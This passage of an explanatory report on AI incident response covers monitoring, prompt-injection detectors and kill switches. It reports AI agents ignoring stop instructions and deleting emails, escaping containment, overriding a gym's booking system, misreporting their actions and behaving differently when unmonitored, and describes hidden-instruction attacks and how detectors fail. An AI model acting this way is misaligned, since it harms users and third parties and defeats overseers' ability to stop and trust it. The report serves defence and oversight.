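| **They can see what happened** | Limited control: staff trace the link to one help page but have no way to stop the assistant using it | Ideal: staff find the page and block it while the assistant goes on answering other questions |
| **They cannot see what happened** | Unmanaged: staff can neither find the source nor stop it | Limited observation: staff can switch off any part but don't know which, so they switch off too much |

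The quadrants help explain why a monitoring product is not enough by itself. It may show the retailer exactly which page is causing the harm, but without control, staff can only watch as more customers receive the link. Nimura advises improving observability and control in a balanced way. An operator that has neither should probably start with control, even if that means only a reliable off switch. It will lose some hours of service without observability, but it will be able to stop the harm.

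The scheme is unfinished as a measuring tool. Nimura calls the two axes "measurable", but the institute's definitions have no units or thresholds, and the quadrants reduce each axis to yes or no. Two operators with very different systems could therefore both place themselves in the ideal quadrant. Nimura suggests a better test, recreating real incidents to check whether the system can detect, analyse, contain and recover from them. The retailer could plant a harmless instruction in a help page, then time how long staff take to find it and count the customers who lose service in the meantime. The exercise would also expose problems with staffing and authority, a side of readiness that Nimura acknowledges AI-IRS does not specifically describe.

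#### Retrieval systems

In a RAG system, an operator that records only questions and answers cannot see which documents the system fetched, so it can't easily tell whether a wrong answer came from a contaminated document, a faulty search service or fabrication by the model. The operator may also have to take the whole system down if staff cannot locate and isolate a problem file. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the example of a dataset that contains personal information by mistake. The institute's remedy is to record searches and retrieved documents, and to build in a way to disable one source or switch to a clean copy.

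One of the institute's hypothetical scenarios shows the difference this could make. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's FAQ that makes its call-centre AI tell customers all returns are free. Returns overwhelm the warehouse, the model's developer and the firm that adapted it both report nothing wrong, and the company suspends its use of AI. In the better version, monitoring catches the edit to the FAQ and the system switches to a backup. Checking files for unauthorised changes and keeping backups are routine IT security, so this scenario supports the agencies' argument at least as much as the institute's. The security team does have to learn that an FAQ now needs the same protection as a program.

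#### Agents

Agents are harder to observe because their decisions are spread over many steps. An agent makes and revises plans, calls outside services and updates its memory, and an error may happen long before anyone sees its effect. The institute wants a record of all these steps and treats each outside call, module and write to memory as something responders can cut off separately. Its example of an agent's error causing a physical event is the warehouse that started up at night.

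Removing one tool from an agent is also less certain to work than blocking a document in a RAG system, because the agent may look for another way to finish its task. NIST, NSA and CISA tell those who train and test highly capable agents to expect the agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. A partial shutdown that relies on the agent staying within the remaining limits is therefore risky unless someone has tested those limits.

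### Should an AI act as incident judge?

The most ambitious part of AI-IRS is what the Japan AI Safety Institute calls "AI as an Incident Judge". It depends on a detailed record of the system's models, training data, tools, memory and the connections between them, which developers and service providers compile and update. When the system behaves abnormally, the judge uses this record to infer which component is responsible and how far the effects reach, then chooses the smallest action that will contain them. The extended runtime, a layer of software around the AI system, carries out the action from a list of measures prepared in advance. The result is added to the record so that the judge can respond faster next time.

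The argument for the judge is that it can respond quickly. If agents can act faster than the people monitoring them, a person who has to read thousands of log entries before responding will usually be too late. The list of prepared measures is also a sensible safeguard, because it should keep the judge from inventing a drastic remedy.

NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. People write that policy beforehand and software applies it, whereas the incident judge would itself work out the cause of an incident and decide how to respond.

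That brings back the difficulty AI-IRS is meant to solve, because an operator that can't explain why its assistant did something would be relying on a second AI whose reasoning may be no easier to check. The second AI would also have to read logs and documents that contain the attacker's text, so a hidden instruction might work on it too. It needs the power to stop other systems, which makes it worth attacking. And because it learns from its own cases, it could record a mistaken diagnosis as fact and then repeat the mistake more quickly.

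The institute's approach book reports no trial of the judge, and its only evidence is hypothetical scenarios in which the technology works. In one, a company's AI gives bad business instructions because its training data contained wrong labels. An incident-response AI finds the bad data, and the system isolates the affected parts and returns the model to a safe state before anyone intervenes. The scenario assumes success at the hardest step, identifying which of many training examples caused the behaviour. An overview of AI-IRS from the Japan AI Safety Institute states that it does not offer a list of best practices.

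NIST's guidance is far more cautious. Nelson, who co-wrote the current SP 800-61, notes that the guide does not presume that defenders use AI. NIST also recorded, from a discussion of accountability at a NIST workshop in January 2026, that keeping a human in the loop remains the current standard. Nimura's account of selective shutdown also includes human fallback, so that people can take over the stopped component's work.

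For now, an operator could reasonably let an AI suggest a diagnosis and take small, reversible steps from an approved list, such as suspending one document source. People should decide when to restore service, retrain a model or delete anything that may be evidence. They should also decide in advance which services are too important for the AI to interrupt, because even a reversible shutdown can do harm in a hospital.

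### Adding to the existing plan

Most practitioners seem to favour adapting ordinary incident response over leaving it unchanged or creating a new discipline. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed comments to the US government on the security of AI agents and found wide agreement that basic cyber security principles still apply but need adapting.

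Speakers at NIST's May workshop on AI incidents seemed to disagree about whether ordinary incident response is enough. In the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, says that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline". James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike calls it a fundamentally new challenge, because responders designed their methods for systems that are simpler, better logged and longer-lived. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security firm, thinks that both "AI is just IT" and "start over" are wrong. All three companies sell security services, so none is a neutral judge of how much existing plans need to change.

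Their practical advice is much closer. Saul wants organisations to list their models, training data and agent tools, decide which logs they will need, and bring machine-learning engineers into rehearsals. Those engineers know the model's history but may never have taken part in an incident response. Lambros keeps the usual cycle and names one weak point in each phase:

- Signs of trouble may appear in the model's reasoning, where ordinary alerts don't look.
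- Containment has to limit what an agent is authorised to do, because isolating part of the network may not stop it.
- Recovery has to produce evidence for the people who oversee the system as well as a repaired system.
- Investigators need a record of the conditions that produced the behaviour, and the operator has to start capturing it before the incident.

NIST is also working on several additions. In May, Raunak and Cihon described a planned workstream for each of their two categories of incident. One will update cyber incident response practices for attacks on AI, and the other will produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The plans respond to the US government's request, in its AI Action Plan, that NIST help include AI in response standards and in response teams' equipment, including the "fly-away kits" they take to an incident.

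NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (IR 8596, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI and organises its advice by the framework's existing outcomes. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, it advises responders to analyse AI-specific evidence such as model logs and to suspend the autonomy of compromised AI systems. Suspending autonomy is a useful option between leaving a system running as normal and shutting it down. For example, an agent might go on drafting payments while a person approves each one. This wouldn't help if the drafts were designed to deceive the approver, so responders would still need to be able to shut the agent down.

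NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, including those from the January workshop. Themes in NIST's summary of the workshop included the need for consistent terms and the profile's stability over time. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026, but the preliminary draft still appeared to be the latest version in early December.

A set of control overlays would go into more detail. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular use from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five proposed use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the outline for the predictive AI overlay, schedules the first drafts for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. The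 project page lists no public draft as of its October update, so NIST has probably missed that date. The volume on agents comes last, although the existing advice fits agents least well.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, has already published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), with a quick-start guide and accompanying playbooks for responders. An operator that needs guidance now can start there, but should test the playbooks on its own system before depending on them.

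| Project | What it adds | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST workstream on attacks | Updated cyber incident response practices | Planned in May 2026 |
| NIST workstream on misuse and malfunction | Recommendations for incidents that cause harm | Planned in May 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile | AI priorities within the Cybersecurity Framework | Preliminary draft from December 2025 |
| Control overlays | Security controls adapted to five uses of AI | Outline of one volume from January 2026; the whole series due in 2027 |
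| CoSAI framework | A response framework with playbooks | Version 1.0 published in October 2025 |

### Where the disagreements are real

The dispute over whether AI needs its own framework is mostly about how to organize the guidance. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that AI-IRS extends existing frameworks and does not replace them, and the agencies that call AI a kind of IT also ask for AI-specific practices. The retailer could put its new procedures in the main incident plan, an appendix or a separate playbook, provided that one team is in charge and staff can find the right page. In October, following an executive order, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the name of its overlays without changing the documents it had already issued.

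The agencies and AI-IRS disagree substantively about how readily to shut a system down. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency, and to make agents stop and ask a person when in doubt. AI-IRS treats an unnecessary shutdown as a serious failure and aims to keep every unaffected part running. The two approaches agree when staff know which part is at fault. Staff usually don't know in the first hour, so the retailer has to choose between disappointing many customers and exposing a few to fraud. The agencies' approach is better for a shopping assistant. Stopping a system that controls a power station could be more dangerous than letting it run, so the institute's concern about unnecessary shutdowns matters more there.

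There is also real disagreement about how much authority to give an AI during an incident, though a few well-designed trials could do a lot to settle it. Another real disagreement is about how the plan should treat malfunctions. A team that prepares only for "agent compromise" will train different people and collect different evidence from one that also expects an agent to fail without an attacker.

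## How are malicious or unexpected outputs detected?

A team can respond to a failure only once somebody notices it. The retailer heard about the bad link from a customer, and it doesn't know how many people received the link before her and didn't report it. The agencies want operators to find such problems themselves by monitoring the system while it runs. Their documents describe in some detail what to monitor, but give much less guidance on how to tell a sign of trouble from ordinary poor performance.

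### What the agencies ask operators to watch

The 2023 *Guidelines* from the NCSC and its partners cover both outputs and inputs. Providers should measure their system's outputs and performance so that they can spot sudden and gradual changes that affect security. For example, the retailer's assistant might start recommending outside websites overnight, or its answers about returns might get slightly worse each month. Staff may not notice the gradual decline because they don't remember how good the answers used to be.

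Providers should also monitor and log requests and prompts to the system, which may include explicit checks for adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data the model learned from. For a fraud detector, this could be a payment in a currency that was not in its training data. The *Guidelines* mention adversarial inputs that exploit the steps that prepare data for a model. For example, an attacker can make a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows something else once the software shrinks it.

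Principle 12 of the UK government's Code of Practice has four provisions on monitoring, but only one is a requirement. Operators "shall" log system and user actions. They "should" also analyse those logs for anomalies and breaches, track performance over time, and monitor the model's internal states where that would help security. An operator could therefore meet the requirement without analysing its logs.

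Internal states are the values inside a model as it runs. The UK government's implementation guide to the Code describes a fraud detector that suddenly gives less weight to a customer's location. This could mean the model has drifted or fraudsters have changed their methods. In the guide's chatbot example, the operator takes no action on internal states because another company runs the model. The retailer's model is also run by another company, so the retailer can monitor its inputs and outputs but not its internal states.

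The list of things to monitor is much longer for agents. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell operators to monitor user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log every change to an agent's identity or privileges. They also recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved specification before it acts, to catch any drift from it.

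The agencies also recommend checking for gaps between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. For example, a purchasing agent might report that it has checked three invoices when the system logs show that it opened one and changed the bank details on it. The agencies want several independent monitoring systems to compare such reports with the logs, and agents to have no write access to the logs. The comparison is useful only if the logs come from the systems the agent acted on, because a log that stores the agent's own summary would repeat any false claims in it.

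The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 recommends making agent monitoring part of security operations, with named people responsible for it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is sensible because the product team may mistake an alert for a bug if no one else sees it.

### Rules, baselines and drift tests

The simplest way to detect a bad output is a fixed rule. The retailer could raise an alert whenever the assistant gives a web address outside the retailer's site. This would have caught the fraudulent link the first time, and anyone reading the alert would understand it. But a rule covers only what somebody thought of in advance, so this one would have missed the attack if the attacker had planted a phone number instead.

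A behavioural baseline records what is normal for a particular system, and software raises an alert when behaviour departs from it. For example, an agent that usually opens 40 contracts a day would trigger an alert by opening 4,000. The operator does not have to describe the attack beforehand, but does need a period of sound behaviour to build the baseline from, and anything already wrong in that period will be treated as normal. The Australian centre and its partners also warn that an attacker using a stolen agent identity can escape detection models tuned to normal behaviour.

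Similar monitoring detected at least one serious incident. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Security teams were monitoring outbound traffic long before language models existed. AISI found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, not counting the time the agents had been active before then.

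A statistical drift test checks whether a change is larger than chance would usually produce. Suppose a filter normally flags 2% of the assistant's answers. In a batch of 500 answers:

- The expected number of flags is 500 × 0.02 = 10.
- The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1.
- If the filter flags 20 answers, the excess is 10 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations, or a 3.2-sigma signal.

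Chance alone would produce 20 or more flags in about one batch in 320. A retailer that tests one batch a day would see a false alarm roughly once a year, which is manageable. If it tested a new batch every hour, it would see one about every two weeks. The operator therefore has to choose the threshold and testing frequency together.

Gradual change is harder to detect. If the rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, a batch of 500 will contain 12 or 13 flagged answers on average, which is within normal daily variation. The retailer would need about 8,000 answers before a rise that small typically gave a 3.2-sigma signal. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which they often aren't. For example, one confusing promotional email can lead a hundred customers to ask the assistant the same question.

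A positive result shows only that something has changed. New products, a new version of the model or a poisoned help page could each double the rate. The test can also miss an attack if the filter doesn't recognise the harmful outputs, because the number of flags then stays the same.

The UK implementation guide recommends statistical tests for drift in its fraud detector but has its chatbot operator take no action on drift, reasoning that user prompts don't train the model. That reasoning is weak, because a chatbot's behaviour can drift without any training on prompts. The guide partly makes up for this by having the operator track user feedback and the share of conversations that need a human.

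### Classifiers, second models and users

An operator can add a classifier to catch instructions hidden in text. The classifier is usually a small model trained on examples of ordinary text and planted instructions. It scores each input, and the software blocks the input or alerts somebody if the score is above a threshold the operator sets. In an agent, the classifier screens each email, web page or database record that a tool returns before the main model reads it. The Australian centre and its partners recommend such filters alongside rules and anomaly detection.

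A second model can check whether the retrieved text or proposed action fits the user's request. This helps because an instruction such as "Forward the invoice to this address" is fine if the user asked for it but can be suspicious otherwise. The agencies suggest a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution, and redundant agents that check each other's outputs. Each review requires another model call, and agents built on the same model may miss the same problems.

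Checking an AI system's actions against the user's request is not always enough to detect harmful ones. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant modified the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had wanted the classes, so a reviewer that checked only whether the actions served the request might have approved them. The reviewer would also have needed to know what the assistant must not do to other people.

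User reports can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule for, as the retailer's customer showed, but they are an unreliable measure of how common a problem is. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected evidence for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. One participant warned that people ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. User reports are even less reliable for detecting a convincing fake page, because its victims have no reason to complain until money disappears.

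### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large service receives a million requests a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of malicious requests, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces:

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the detector's error rates seem low, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one. If each alarm takes an analyst two minutes to review, a single day's alarms will take more than 330 hours.

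Raising the sensitivity to 100% would find one more attack every 10 days and would not reduce the number of false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, leaving about 100 false alarms a day. Even if the stricter threshold cut sensitivity to 70%, staff would find seven real attacks among 107 alarms, which one person could read in a morning.

The service would then miss three attacks a day, so the threshold should depend on how much harm a missed attack could do. For a tool that sends payments, the operator might accept many false alarms and automatically pause each flagged request. For questions about opening hours, the operator could record the score without alerting anyone. The Australian centre and its partners similarly advise prioritising high-risk cases, including those where a guardrail was triggered or a human reviewer refused an action.

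A second check can also shorten the queue. If another detector with the same error rates examined only the flagged requests, it would leave about 100 false alarms and 9.8 true alarms, as long as the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Detectors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so combining different kinds of evidence works better. For example, a suspicious sentence in an email deserves much more attention if the agent that read it then tries to contact an unfamiliar server.

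### How injection detectors perform on unfamiliar inputs

Recent tests suggest that 99% sensitivity with 1% false positives is optimistic for text that is new to the detector. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors and two general-purpose models used as reviewers. Two of the test sets, AgentDojo and τ-bench, consist of simulated tasks for agents. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model to produce tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data. The third test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers about code with instructions hidden in them.

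The table shows six of the results. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold on harmless AgentDojo outputs. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. For the last three columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless inputs in that test set.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
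|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as reviewer | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector in the study on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. It gave the maximum score to a harmless message confirming a password change. Liu traced its success on BIPIA to its training data, which included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. In 2025, the firm Mozilla.ai had compared nine open detectors on BIPIA tasks and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. An operator who relied on that comparison could have chosen a detector that would miss nearly every attack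 on the operator's agent.

PIGuard was no better at catching attack instructions that had appeared in its training data. That data contained 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs carrying new ones. Horizon-Labs, whose training used agent-style inputs, scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack text in the training sources available for inspection.

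The reviewers' results also depended on the question Liu asked them, which was whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. On BIPIA, the other reviewer, Qwen, caught 69% of one type of code attack but only 1% of instructions that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not test other prompts, so a better one might narrow the gap.

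Even the best figures are not good enough for the service with a million requests. Liu's threshold allows 1% false positives, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could be as high as almost 0.9%. The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who studied a detector and adapted to it would evade it more often, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

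*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) helps explain why detectors look better in tests than in use. Fomin, who works at Zenity, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models. The usual test holds back some samples from every dataset. In that test, the classifier for one model scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time (an AUC of 0.996). When Fomin instead held back a whole dataset at a time, the figure fell to 91.2%.

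The drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points across four models. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. If every sample from a collection of business emails is harmless, a classifier can score well by treating anything that looks like a business email as safe, which is where an attacker would hide an instruction. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features Fomin analysed were such shortcuts, and standard remedies did not close the gap. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites other evaluations that reached similar conclusions and that fix a low false-positive rate before comparing detectors.

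*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests three kinds of unfamiliar input. Some change the subject, such as by using medical or legal vocabulary. Others change the structure, such as by wrapping the same prompt in a data format or burying it in a longer passage. The third kind disguises the text, such as with digits in place of letters or invisible characters. Changes of structure mainly cause false alarms. Similarly, Liu found that removing the field names from AgentDojo records cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% at its default threshold, with almost no change in the attacks it caught. A routine software update that changes the format of a tool's output could therefore cause many false alarms.

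Detectors can also perform poorly on long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on paper reviews, résumé screening, email summaries and code reviews, using one style of attack. Two detectors flagged every document, harmless or not, and two others flagged none. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 95% of the harmless inputs in the email task, whereas Liu measured at most 0.6% on agent tool outputs. The studies differ in more than document length, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but it is a strong reason not to assume that an error rate measured in one use applies to another.

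The obvious remedy is to set the threshold using the operator's own traffic. *PVDetector* (2026) does this for agents with a specific purpose, choosing a threshold that flags at most one of 100 harmless queries. The method is right, but the sample is small for an operator's needs, because one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. The large service receives that many in under an hour, but a small charity might need years.

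How often a detector raises false alarms is easier to predict than how often it catches attacks. In Liu's study, detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but their rankings for catching attacks on one benchmark poorly predicted their rankings on the other. An operator can also measure false alarms without staging attacks, and should do so before buying a detector.

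### Logs, speed and privacy

All these methods need records, but the Australian centre and its partners admit that AI agents' records are difficult to use. Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce huge logs, and much of the content can be repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps the critical information, but they don't explain how to decide what is critical before an incident happens.

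Some actions are never logged because tools can operate outside the monitored boundary. An agent's logs may show that it sent a file to a conversion tool but not what the tool did with it. The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use such a tool to leak data unnoticed. Rao and colleagues add that logging is often fragmented across distributed infrastructure and that staff may use AI services through personal accounts, for which the employer has no logs. When a vendor runs the model, the operator depends on the vendor for some of the logs.

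Even a complete log is of limited use when agents act faster than people can monitor them. Participants in NIST's workshops raised a similar problem with human review as systems grow. The UK's NCSC nevertheless warns that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, as quoted in Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. Taken literally, this standard would rule out many agents already in use.

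The advice can be read to mean that dangerous actions must be checked before they happen, since an alert that arrives a second after a database is deleted is of limited use. After the AISI incident, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly told UKTN (2026) that detection alone after the fact "will not be enough". The Australian centre and its partners advise having a person approve high-impact actions in advance and holding any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it.

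Rao and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model could behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it expects none. If so, a baseline from a closely supervised trial could be misleading, which is another reason to compare an agent's account of its actions with records it cannot see or edit.

Privacy concerns lead to conflicting UK advice on logging prompts. The 2023 *Guidelines* advise providers to log prompts for investigation, in line with data protection requirements. The later implementation guide advises the chatbot operator to avoid logging full prompts or responses unless they are anonymised or explicitly needed for troubleshooting. It suggests keeping metadata such as times, session identifiers and response times, which the operator in its example retains for a year.

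If the retailer had followed that example, its log would show that a customer used the assistant at 10:14 and got an answer in two seconds, but not the link. Staff could not search the log for other customers who had received the link. The exception for troubleshooting would come too late, because past conversations cannot be recorded retroactively.

The concern behind the advice is justified, because customers type addresses, medical details and card numbers into chatbots. The NCSC and its partners tell providers to treat logs as sensitive data. The retailer could reduce the conflict by keeping the parts that matter most for an investigation, such as the web addresses in each answer, the help pages the system fetched, the model version and the filter's score. It could hold the full text for a few days in encrypted storage that only named staff can access, and keep it longer only if an alert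 or complaint gives a reason to. It would still need to check that this complies with data protection law.

### Why the guidance gives no numbers

The monitoring provisions in the *Guidelines*, the UK Code, its implementation guide and *Careful adoption* set no numerical alert thresholds. The implementation guide advises an alert when a chatbot's failed queries "exceed a threshold", and the Code ties continuous monitoring to the organisation's risk appetite.

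Rao and colleagues report that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, which makes common standards difficult, and they list how to set baselines and deviation thresholds as an unsolved problem. For example, a false-positive rate of 1% means two false alarms a day for a service that handles 200 requests a day, and 10,000 for one that handles a million. A universal threshold would be wrong for most operators, and attackers could use a published one to work out how much they could do without being noticed.

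That justifies leaving out the numbers, but the agencies could still have explained how an operator should choose its own. One reasonable method is to base the threshold on how many alarms staff can review. If the retailer handles 5,000 conversations a day and its staff can review 20 alarms, it can tolerate a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. It should run the detector over its own harmless conversations and set the threshold to produce that rate, then plant some test attacks to see how many the detector catches at that threshold. It should repeat both steps whenever the model, the instructions or the format of the data changes. If the detector misses most of the planted attacks, the retailer should rely less on detection and restrict what the assistant can show or do.

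## How is a misbehaving system stopped without causing more damage?

Suppose the retailer now has an AI agent that can pay refunds, and it starts paying 40 refunds a minute to people who are owed nothing. Staff need about 15 minutes to find the cause. If they let the agent run until then, it will pay 600 wrong refunds, or £18,000 at an average of £30 each. They could switch the agent off at once, but it also answers delivery questions and changes orders, so customers would lose those services.

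In its interim advice of August 2026, the NCSC says an operator must have a way to "pull the plug" on an agent at once, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. This applies whether the operator detects an incident or somebody else reports one. The NCSC therefore encourages operators to make an agent's activity easy to trace, for example by adding identifying information to its outbound messages, so that someone whose server the agent is probing knows whom to contact.

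### What pulling the plug involves

Ending the agent's program may not be enough. Other software may restart it automatically, its sub-agents may still be working, and scripts it wrote earlier can run without it. The NCSC says operators may also need to restrict network access rapidly and cut the link between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model. Cutting that link prevents the agent from deciding what to do next, while blocking network access keeps leftover scripts from reaching outside systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also recommends keeping the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service separate where possible, which gives responders several places to disconnect it.

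The largest systems are harder to stop because they run on many machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they depend on. OpenAI told Axios that it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On 20 September, ten days after that article, one of OpenAI's internal research models escaped a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The agent ran for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), and in that time the retailer's agent would have paid 6,000 wrong refunds.

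A stop that depends on the agent's cooperation is even less reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent used by Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, deleted her emails in bulk. She had told it not to act without her approval, but it ignored her repeated instructions to stop and kept going until she cut it off. An agent receives an instruction to stop as text, like its other instructions. The NCSC warns that an agent on a long task can lose important constraints when software compresses the earlier part of its context, and it tells operators not to rely on prompting alone.

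The stop therefore has to work from outside the agent. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests a separate control interface that has higher privileges than the AI system and keeps working when the system misbehaves. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for a person and a breaker for repetitive loops. Hemingway recommends that such controls "fail closed", meaning that the agent stops if it loses contact with the switch. If the control fails open instead, the agent carries on, so an attacker or a network fault that takes out the switch also removes the protection.

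### The measures, from narrow to broad

The retailer has several options between doing nothing and shutting everything down. The table lists them in their usual order, although the order depends heavily on how an operator has built its system. For example, revoking a credential that opens only one tool affects only that tool.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | Evidence it may destroy |
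|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action or output | Whatever matches a rule, such as refunds above £50 | Everything else, including the cause | The blocked attempts, if the filter doesn't record them |
| Remove a data source | Errors that come from that source | The agent, its tools and anything it has already copied into memory | The harmful text, if staff delete it instead of disabling it |
| Disable a tool | One kind of action, whatever prompted it | Conversations and all other tools | Jobs waiting in the tool's queue, if disabling it clears them |
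| Revoke credentials | Actions that need them, including those of a thief with a copy | The agent's planning, and any session that a service doesn't recheck | The link between log entries and the agent, if staff delete its account |
| Reduce autonomy | Actions that no person has approved | Planning and drafting, sound or not | Little, though the agent's later behaviour may not match the incident |
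| Switch to another model | Faults in the original model | The same prompts, data, tools and permissions | The chance to reproduce the fault, if the vendor withdraws the old version |
| Isolate the system | Contact with customers, attackers and other systems | The agent, on its own machine | Logs that the system can no longer send out |
| Shut the system down | New activity by the agent | Payments already sent, and scripts or copies on other machines | The agent's working memory and temporary files |

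Narrow measures tend to depend on a diagnosis. Removing a help page works only if that page is the cause. If the cause is an instruction planted on the page, replacing the model won't help, because the new model will follow it as readily as the old one did. Staff can disable the refund tool without knowing why the agent is paying refunds, but they need to know that refunds are the only problem, because an agent that can't pay a refund might offer gift cards instead.

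Some products now let operators choose how much of an AI system to stop. The software company MuleSoft sells one that can stop a single request, a conversation, one agent or everything belonging to an organisation. It argues that operators hesitate to use an emergency stop when the signal is ambiguous. MuleSoft has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is reasonable, because staff will probably act sooner if they can undo a stop in seconds than if they fear losing a whole morning's trade.

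A pause is often better than a stop for the same reason, and it also protects evidence. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a quarantine, or soft pause, which suspends one thread of work or a queue of transactions without crashing the agent. If the retailer holds the refund queue, no more money leaves, and staff have time to copy the agent's memory, instructions and recent documents. If they copy everything before holding the queue, and that takes five minutes, another 200 refunds go out.

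### Design measures that make a narrow stop possible

Responders can use these options only if somebody built them into the system. In *Careful adoption*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend most of the necessary design measures, but mainly as ways to prevent incidents.

The most basic measure is to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. If a refund agent shares an account with a stock agent and two members of staff, disabling the account stops all of them, and the logs can't show which one paid the refunds. The agencies also want a register of approved agents, and want services to refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. Removing an agent's entry would then lock it out everywhere.

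Sub-agents complicate this because the main agent may have passed authority to them. The agencies say agents should not delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. During an incident, the retailer can use that record to find the other agents it has to stop, and the expiry times limit the damage from any it misses.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent can keep acting after staff revoke its account. Many services accept an access token, a temporary digital pass, without checking with its issuer that it is still valid. If the refund agent has just received a one-hour token, it can keep paying refunds for up to an hour after its account is revoked. With a five-minute token, the delay is five minutes at most. The NCSC also suggests that, where possible, a proxy (an intermediary program) add the credential to each request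 so that the agent never sees it. Staff can then cut off access at the proxy, and the agent has no credential to copy or leak.

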